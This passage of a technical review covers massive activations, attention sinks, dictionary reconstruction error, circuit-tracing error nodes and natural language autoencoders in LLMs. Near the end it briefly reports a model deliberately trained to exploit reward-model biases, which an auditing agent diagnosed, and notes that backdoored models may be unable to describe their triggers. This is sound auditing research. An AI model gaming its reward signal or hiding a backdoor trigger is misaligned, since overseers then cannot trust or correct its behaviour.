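Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether two LLaMA2 models needed their massive activations by changing these values at the layer where they first appeared. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests, where guessing would score about 40%.

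| Change | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no damage. The models depended on the steady level of the massive activations but not on the small variations around it, as with the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz studied.

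Earlier studies had also given evidence that a few coordinates could matter this much. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing a few "outlier dimensions" disrupted BERT. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues described "outlier features" in larger models. These are coordinates with large values at many tokens, and compressed models had to preserve them accurately to keep working well. Outlier features differ from massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 definition to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, they found 10 and 25 outlier features respectively, none of them in the coordinates with massive activations.

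LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. One of its activation coordinates is large at every position. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing this coordinate made the model repeat itself endlessly, whereas removing the largest coordinate from Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced its accuracy on a small set of maths problems.

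#### Single weights

In 2024, Yu and colleagues traced massive activations to "super weights", individual parameters in the matrices that MLPs use to write to the residual stream. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal experiment. Setting the known super weights of OLMo-7B to zero raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, probably because picking the likeliest of four given answers is easier than predicting text.

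They also removed the largest weights from five other models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse doesn't happen in every language model. But they chose those weights by size alone, so they may have missed super weights in those models.

Super weights are also poor targets for training. Training only the 4,096 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy on the science questions from 61% to about 26%, while training the same number of random weights in the same matrices raised it to 64%.

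#### Models that barely notice

Not every model depends on its massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. These are some of the results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity with massive activations at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
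| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

A model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, at most a few hundred thousand here. The first two models did far worse than that because they confidently predicted the wrong tokens. In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, perplexity changed by less than 1%. Setting the values to their average did almost no harm in any model.

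Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The damage tended to be greater when the values rose within a few layers, stayed level and then fell quickly, but Gemma-7B didn't fit this pattern.

Some of the mild results may understate how much the models depend on these values. The intervention changed only one layer, and the values in Falcon-2-11B rise in several steps, so later layers may have restored part of what the intervention removed.

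A model can also need steady signals other than massive activations. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) studied the average direction of the residual stream in Phi-2, leaving out the first 16 positions, where the sinks are. This direction keeps most MLP neurons below their firing threshold. Removing it from one layer made strong firing about nine times as common. Removing it from another layer raised the loss by 0.49 nats, while fixing the massive activations at constant values raised it by 0.09. Researchers often subtract this average before analysing activations, which would hide a signal that the model uses.

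### How they grow during training

Which coordinates carry massive activations depends largely on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. All three models had developed an attention sink, but someone who checked only whether the same coordinates recurred might have called those coordinates noise.

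The coordinates that end up largest emerge early in training. In one run of 143,000 steps, the final top three were already the largest after about 4,000. Other large coordinates then gradually shrank, and the top three's share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

The three remaining coordinates partly duplicate each other. At step 16,000, removing any one of them reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

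Weight decay limits how large massive activations become. In models that McClendon and colleagues trained, the peak size was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so four times as much decay would halve the peak. Without decay, the values never peaked during the experiment. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but made perplexity slightly worse. Much of a massive activation's size therefore seems unnecessary.

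These values survive weight decay because of the optimiser, AdamW, even though weight decay is usually argued to remove whatever the loss doesn't strongly support. In Pythia-410M, the gradient supporting them was about a hundredth of what it would take to balance the decay. But AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so a weak gradient that keeps pointing the same way can produce a large step. McClendon and colleagues found that the adjusted gradient was strong enough to outweigh the decay for the large coordinates, but close to zero for random ones.

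Researchers also changed the weights that write the largest coordinate of the sink token's vector while training a 51-million-parameter model. When they set those weights to zero, further training rebuilt the coordinate, and when they doubled them, it shrank back. Other large coordinates behaved in much the same way, so training seems to regulate the vector's total size rather than one particular coordinate.

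One proposed explanation for massive activations is that they stabilise training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so it collects gradients from all of them. During backpropagation, normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the token's vector, so a larger vector means a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues' measurements fit this relationship closely. If this is their main purpose, massive activations would be useful during training even if the finished model could be adjusted to work without them.

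### Models designed without them

The strongest evidence that massive activations are an artefact is that some models never develop them, or develop much weaker ones. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch in which each attention head had an extra key and value that didn't depend on the text. This gave the head somewhere to put spare attention, and the model didn't develop massive activations.

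Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested other changes by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
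| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Standard, with loss measured only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each number separately, so a huge value in one coordinate can't shrink the others. The model still developed attention sinks, but through a mechanism that didn't need extreme values. The model in the last row had fewer sinks but much larger activations. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but neither requires the other.

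The gates reduced both. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current token's vector, so it can switch the head off without a sink. Gates that didn't depend on that vector left most of the sinks in place. This is good evidence that sinks serve a function that gates can serve instead. It may also help explain why three of the four models without massive activations in Chen and colleagues' survey were from the Qwen3.5 family, which has gates of this kind.

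Not all the fixes transfer between models, and perplexity doesn't always reflect the harm they do. Owen and colleagues confirmed that the extra keys and values reduced massive activations in GPT-2, but the model did consistently worse on HellaSwag. In a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the same change left the largest activation at about 1,500 and lowered average accuracy from 50.3% to 49.6%. Combining it with a method that controls the spread of the weights reduced the largest activation to 158 and raised accuracy to 52.0%.

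### What softmax attention requires

Those who think these phenomena have a function base their case mostly on attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which the tokens' vectors become too similar to tell apart after many attention layers. A head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing from the other tokens, which slows the mixing.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks can't be done without a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Heads in real models do similar things. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text.

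A single attention layer's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$ and $V$ is a matrix that determines what the head copies from it. The argument runs as follows:

1. At an ordinary position the output has to be close to zero, but the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ must still add up to 1.
2. If much of that weight falls on ordinary tokens, $V$ has to map their vectors almost to zero.
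3. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of those same vectors, which it can't do if $V$ has erased them.
4. So nearly all the weight at ordinary positions has to go to the start token, which has no content to copy.

For networks with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at one position. If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights no longer have to add up to 1, and Ran-Milo shows that a single layer can then do the task perfectly without a sink.

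The theorem doesn't show that massive activations are necessary. In the toy task, a separate coordinate marks the start token, so the model can identify that token without a massive activation. Large language models that use DynamicTanh can also form attention sinks without massive activations.

Many trained models need their massive activations because the rest of the network developed around them, but a model can be trained to predict text about equally well without them. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement over whether they are necessary. Similarly, a softmax model needs attention sinks if it has to use them to switch heads on and off, but a model with gates can do without most of them.

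#### A redesigned residual stream

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested a different explanation. Massive activations might be a way of coping with the residual stream's two conflicting roles, as a scratchpad for intermediate work and as the place where the final answer builds up. Vemula gave small models two streams, one that layers could overwrite and a protected one that they could only add to. The models made their predictions from the protected stream alone.

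An outlier still appeared in the protected stream. These are the results for models with 290 million parameters and similar perplexity. A concentration of 1 means the outlier was as large at the start token as elsewhere.

| Design | Largest coordinate relative to the median | Concentration on the start token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams | 7.0 | 3.36 |
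| Two streams, with a stronger penalty on writing to the protected one | 6.3 | 4.69 |

Vemula takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function. The result counts against the idea that the conflict between the two roles causes the outlier. But the models still used softmax attention, so any need for a sink remained. Normalising queries and keys removed the concentration on the start token without clearly making the models worse, which suggests that the concentration wasn't necessary. The outliers were also far smaller than massive activations in large models, and Vemula trained each design only once.

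#### Spikes that follow the softmax layers

Some newer models use softmax attention in only a few layers. The other layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and doesn't need weights that add up to 1. If massive activations exist to serve softmax attention, they should appear near the softmax layers.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that in ten models with widely spaced softmax layers, the values at the sink token peaked immediately before a softmax layer at least 99.4% of the time. When they trained new models with a single softmax layer at different depths, the spike moved with the layer. Adding gates to the softmax layers made the spikes much smaller but left a weak peak.

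Setting the four largest values at the first token to zero before every softmax layer in six trained models lowered average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, but accuracy on one test of finding a hidden item in a long text fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. Removing four random coordinates instead had little effect in the two models where this was tested.

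The opposite intervention, keeping the values high between softmax layers without retraining, raised average accuracy from 35.3% to 37.1% on four tests of retrieving information from real documents. Perplexity barely changed, from 11.629 to 11.624. A model without massive activations could therefore match a standard one on perplexity and still be worse at retrieval, which most of the comparisons between designs didn't measure.

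## What dictionaries leave unexplained

Researchers usually measure how much reconstruction error matters by average loss, which can hide what a model relies on. The error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, where $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Researchers can identify and study a massive activation or a dense latent, but the error is only what remains after a subtraction, so it may combine several unrelated things, including the effects of inaccuracies in the dictionary.

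### An error that stops shrinking

Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, but the errors don't seem to be heading for zero. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to their dictionaries for GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, $k$ is the number active on each token, and $L$ is one minus the variance explained. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so adding latents can't reduce it. With $k = 128$, the formula gives these values:

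| Latents | First term | Second term | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |

According to this fit, a dictionary with 128 active latents per token could explain at most about 82% of the variance. The constant is slightly larger with fewer active latents, at 0.199 for $k = 32$.

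Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant term. They suggest that activations may contain another kind of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which has no recurring directions for a dictionary to learn. If noise is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions and the dictionary can use only one latent at a time, the error falls roughly as $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. With $d = 1{,}000$, a dictionary a thousand times larger would reduce the error by only 1.4%, so the error would look constant on a graph.

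The constant error term in the fit can't hold at every dictionary size. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction. The fit describes only the sizes they trained, and an error that shrinks very slowly would match the data about as well. The fit also shows only that the unexplained part of the activation is hard to compress into a few directions, not whether the model uses it.

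### The argument from recovered loss

To find out whether the model uses what a dictionary misses, researchers splice the reconstruction into the running model and measure the rise in loss. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A score like GPT-4's 98.2% invites the following argument:

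1. With the reconstruction in place, the model keeps nearly all of its performance.
2. So whatever the reconstruction omits contributes very little.
3. A part that contributes very little is noise.

The first premise depends on the scale. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats and zeroing the layer raises it to 12.0. A score of 98.2% then corresponds to a spliced loss of 2.18. If it takes ten times as much training compute to lower the loss from 2.18 to 2.0, the splice has cancelled the benefit of 90% of the compute. These losses are made up, but the 90% matches the result for GPT-4.

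The second premise doesn't account for how the damage is distributed across tokens. If an error adds 5 nats of loss on one token in a thousand and none elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. A dictionary could therefore omit everything the model has learned about an uncommon subject and still recover almost all the loss.

The third premise gets the test for noise backwards. Removing harmful interference should lower the loss, and removing variation that later layers ignore should leave it unchanged. A reliable rise in loss, even a small one, is evidence that the substitution disturbed something the model uses.

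However, the rise in loss doesn't prove that the missing part of the activation was useful either. Suppose the activation is $(2, 0)$ and the dictionary reconstructs it as $(2, 1)$ because a latent fires by mistake. The error is $(0, -1)$, and splicing in the reconstruction may well raise the loss. But the original activation had no component along the second axis, so any increase comes from what the dictionary added and isn't evidence of a hidden feature.

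### Comparing the error with a random one

If reconstruction error were unrelated to the model's computation, it should do about as much harm as a random change of the same size. Gurnee (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*. Using 2 million tokens of text, Gurnee replaced activations with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals, then measured how much the model's predictions changed.

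The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities $p_i$ with the new ones $q_i$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence can detect changes that the loss misses. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If splicing swaps the probabilities of the wrong tokens, the loss stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is 0.42. One reader of Gurnee's post doubted that every such change is worth explaining, since some differences among wrong tokens might be noise.

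Depending on the layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. They also raised the loss by two to four times as much, so the result didn't depend on counting changes among wrong tokens. The gap remained when Gurnee changed only one token's activation, which rules out errors that build up across tokens as the main cause. The reconstructions being too short, a common fault of older dictionaries, didn't fully explain the gap either. The results varied widely between tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random point, and others did far more. For dictionaries trained on the output of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

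#### Activation plateaus

The large ratio could mean that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful, or that random changes are unusually harmless. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, give evidence for the second. They rotated activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions. When they started from a real activation, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but when they started from a randomly generated vector, the predictions began to change immediately. Real activations seem to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect.

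They suggest that the plateaus come from error correction. Superposition causes interference between features, so later layers may treat small readings of a feature as zero. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and a random change of length 10 typically alters the reading along any one direction by only $10/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.36$. A change of the same length along a feature's direction alters that feature's reading by 10. A later neuron that responds only to readings of at least 1 would filter out the random change but respond to the change along the feature's direction.

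Janiak and colleagues (2024) also found stable regions around activations in transformers, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). But these regions don't by themselves prove that the model corrects errors. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that GPT-2 might behave strangely when given unnatural vectors, in a way that happens to match the theory's prediction.

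#### A more realistic baseline

Random directions are also a poor comparison because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random direction is, on average, spread evenly across all 768 dimensions, so much of the change goes into dimensions in which real activations hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) therefore used two other baselines. One was the difference between two real activations from texts unrelated to the one being changed. The other was the difference between two random vectors generated with the same means and correlations as real activations.

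Both baselines changed the predictions much more than directions chosen without regard to the shape of the activations. In layer 6, the reconstruction error had almost the same effect as the second baseline, across dictionaries with different numbers of active latents. The match was looser in some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Their work also weakened Heimersheim and Mendel's finding, in the earlier plateau study, that moving towards another real activation had an especially large effect. The method in that study partly subtracted the original activation, which is disruptive in itself.

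Reconstruction errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size, but that doesn't make them noise. If the model represents concepts as directions, two real activations differ in the features that are present in one text and absent from the other. An error that does as much damage as such a difference is about as disruptive as replacing some of the model's features with others. Gurnee's original comparison showed that the model can filter out a random change of this size, but it evidently doesn't filter out the reconstruction error.

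The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. End-to-end dictionaries, which are trained to be sparse and to preserve the model's predictions, tend to leave large errors that change the predictions very little. Some of what an ordinary dictionary reconstructs must therefore be variation that the model doesn't need. Small errors can also matter. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary training neglects features that have small values but a strong influence on the output. Omitting a feature with a value of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error, however much the feature affects the output.

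### What the error is made of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what the error contains. They start from a cautious version of the usual hypothesis, in which only some of the activation is a sparse sum of feature directions $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$. If the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features, imperfectly, its error has three parts:

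$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not yet learned}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{mistakes by the dictionary}}$$

The hats mark the dictionary's versions of each strength and direction. $D(x)$ covers anything that isn't a sparse sum of directions, from random noise to a signal the model uses on every token.

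Nobody can observe the three parts separately, so Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a simple linear formula could predict from the activation. They used published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from 300 texts. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which also excluded the first token, where massive activations can inflate variance scores. They fitted each formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest.

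#### Predicting the size of the error

The first formula multiplies the activation by a fixed vector $a$ to predict the squared length of the error:

$$a \cdot x \approx \lVert e \rVert^2$$

The activation typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the reconstruction error, though less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token itself, the length of the activation or the number of active latents, generally did less well, although the token did better than the activation in the first few layers. Small and larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

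To see why a linear formula could work, suppose a dictionary has missed two perpendicular features, with strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they are present. Let $a$ be 2 times the first direction plus 3 times the second. The formula then gives 4 when only the first feature is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are, which are the squared lengths of the missing part.

If random noise along some direction is equally likely to be positive or negative, its squared size has no linear relationship with its value, so no choice of $a$ will predict that size. The high scores therefore suggest that much of the error consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned. The evidence isn't conclusive, since noise that was stronger in some kinds of text would also have a partly predictable size.

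#### Linear and nonlinear error

The second formula predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$:

$$\text{linear error} = Bx, \qquad \text{nonlinear error} = e - Bx$$

The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and for a smaller share in larger dictionaries. It did more than correct for reconstructions being about 10% shorter than the activations. A correction for length alone would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was around 0.5.

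The linear part of the error can be noise. If a dictionary doesn't represent some direction at all, $B$ can copy the activation's value along that direction, whether or not that value means anything. The nonlinear part also need not come from a nonlinear feature in the model. Suppose a latent stays at zero until its feature reaches a strength of 0.5. At a strength of 0.3 the error is 0.3, and at 0.8 it is zero. No linear formula fits this pattern, but the nonlinearity comes from the dictionary's threshold, since the feature itself is an ordinary direction.

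Engels and colleagues then measured how much of the activation neither the dictionary nor the linear formula could explain:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same, while the linear part kept shrinking. If both trends continue, even an enormous dictionary will not reduce the nonlinear part. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, but there were too few dictionaries to measure this trend well.

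#### Does the nonlinear part matter?

Engels and colleagues took one Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose error had linear and nonlinear parts of about the same size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability.

These differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features. But the differences are small for two parts that are supposed to be different in kind, and an SAE still explained about two-fifths of the nonlinear part. The descriptions are weak evidence either way, because latents from SAEs trained on random networks can also score well.

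They then added each part back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than that. So the nonlinear part does affect later layers. But restoring it may help only because this removes mistakes that the dictionary introduced, in which case the model would not have needed the nonlinear part as a separate signal.

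Engels and colleagues found some support for that interpretation in a test where they knew the answer. They treated a dictionary's reconstructions as real activations, passed them through the dictionary again, and added noise in one of two places. Noise added to the activations, to imitate a dense signal, mostly showed up in their estimate of the dense signal (a correlation of 0.98). Noise added to the output, to imitate the dictionary's mistakes, mostly showed up in the nonlinear part (0.90). The method therefore works on artificial activations of this kind, but it failed on another set made from random directions.

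If the nonlinear part is mostly mistakes, a better encoder would probably reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but chose the active latents with a slower, more careful search. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. This suggests that badly chosen latents are not the main cause. The directions themselves could still be wrong, as they are when one latent absorbs part of another feature.

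### Rare, curved or dense

The three parts of the error call for different remedies, and curved features add another possibility.

| What the dictionary is missing | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|
| Rare features | More latents, or training on the kind of text where the features occur |
| Curved features | More latents, though perhaps impossibly many |
| Dense signal | More active latents per token, or a separate channel that is always on |
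| Nothing, because the dictionary made a mistake | Better directions or a better encoder |

There is good evidence that rare features make up some of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialised dictionaries left smaller errors, and a linear formula could predict less of what remained, as we would expect if the general dictionaries had omitted medical features for lack of room. Adding the missing features still didn't remove all the error.

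Curved features are a possibility because some quantities don't fit on a line. In separate work in 2024, Engels and other colleagues found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. But a dictionary can represent a circle well with only a few latents. If only one latent can be active at a time, 8 evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the circle's variance unexplained, and 16 leave 1.3%. If two can be active, four latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct the circle exactly.

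If a dictionary covers a curved surface with $D$ dimensions one latent at a time, the error falls roughly as $n^{-2/D}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Doubling the number of latents divides the error by four for a circle, where $D = 1$, but lowers it by only about 7% when $D = 20$. A set of high-dimensional features could therefore produce a nonlinear error that looks constant as the dictionary grows, even if each feature had a clear meaning. It isn't clear how common these shapes are in language models, because the best-known example of a feature that no linear subspace contains comes from small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

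A dense signal would produce a constant error for another reason. Suppose 200 perpendicular quantities vary a little on every token. A dictionary that can use 60 latents per token could represent at most 60 of these quantities, and only by leaving out everything else. Adding latents would not help, because the dictionary could still use only 60 per token. Dictionaries do learn some dense latents, but probably only where the variance is large enough to justify using a latent so often.

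In Engels and colleagues' data, the total error seemed to level off slightly above its nonlinear part. They interpret the gap as dense signal and suggest giving dictionaries a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents, which would test the idea. Even if the channel removed the gap, researchers would still have to find out what the model does with the signal.

### Error nodes in circuit diagrams

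Researchers who trace how a model produces an answer add the error to their diagram as an "error node", a component with no description, because removing the error would change the answer. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, the latents and the error node together reproduce the activation exactly.

A 2025 study by Marks and colleagues used error nodes to find sparse feature circuits, which are small sets of latents that carry out a task. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, about 100 latents could account for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match a verb to its subject, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that they preserved about a fifth of the model's performance when everything outside them was set to its average. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream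 severely disrupted the model, so the circuit with readable latents depended on a component that nobody had interpreted.

Attribution graphs use the same device on larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a dictionary whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. For a particular prompt, the researchers build the graph in three steps:

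1. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at the values they had when the original model read the prompt.
2. They add an error node at every token and layer to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's.
3. They trace how strongly each latent and error node affects later ones, and finally the scores for the next token.

The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but this doesn't measure how much the latents explain. The error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses, so the match would be exact even if the transcoder had learned nothing and the error nodes carried the MLPs' entire output.

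The replacement score is more informative. It is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that pass only through latents. For the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. So even with the cross-layer transcoder, about 39% of the paths, by strength, passed through at least one error node.

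This is much larger than the transcoder's reconstruction error of 11.5%. A single error node on a path leaves it partly unexplained. If a fifth of the influence at each step came from error nodes, for example, only 64% of the influence would remain in fully described paths after two steps. A dictionary that explains most of the variance at each layer can therefore leave much of a calculation unexplained.

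The score also doesn't measure everything the graph leaves unexplained. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. A strong error node also doesn't necessarily contain an undiscovered feature. It may be correcting a latent that fired too strongly, as the error corrected the mistaken latent in the example with $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$.

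### Putting activations into words

A dictionary can describe an activation only as a weighted sum of the directions it has learned. Text is more flexible, and a description in words could in principle include a rare combination of ideas or a feature with a curved shape. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used text in place of latents. Their method trains two copies of the language model:

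1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

Both copies first train on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote about what a language model might be representing at the end of a passage. Without this training, the verbaliser sometimes wrote garbled text.

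For three Claude models, the finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the verbaliser's descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced this score only slightly, so their exact wording doesn't seem to carry much hidden information.

Some descriptions identified information that affected the model's behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model began to answer, as though the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated only the question into English. In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse,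 converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

Another experiment suggests that text descriptions can capture something a dictionary misses. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An AI agent then had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Using the verbaliser's text descriptions, the agent could find the underlying cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models. This fits the view that dictionaries omit rare features, although the verbaliser had the advantage of starting as a copy of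 the model under investigation, with the same knowledge.

#### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. For Opus 4.6, a grader judged 64% of claims about a text's theme correct, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. For example, the verbaliser might correctly indicate that a passage was about Korean historical records but name a source the passage didn't mention. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

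*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (2026) shows that the reconstruction score depends little on accurate descriptions. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after training |
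|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

Training reduced the plausibility of the first autoencoder's claims from 21% to 7.6%, even as its reconstructions improved. The one for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate than both autoencoders, though it explained less of the variance.

One likely reason is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few correct details. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, it still explained 67% of the variance. The reconstructor may also learn which false claims tend to accompany which kinds of text, so it can get information from a statement that would mislead a human reader.

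An autoencoder can explain 70% of the variance without 70% of the activation having an accurate description in words. The unexplained 30% may include details that don't fit into the description, information the verbaliser hasn't learned to include, and noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

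## How much of the network one prediction needs

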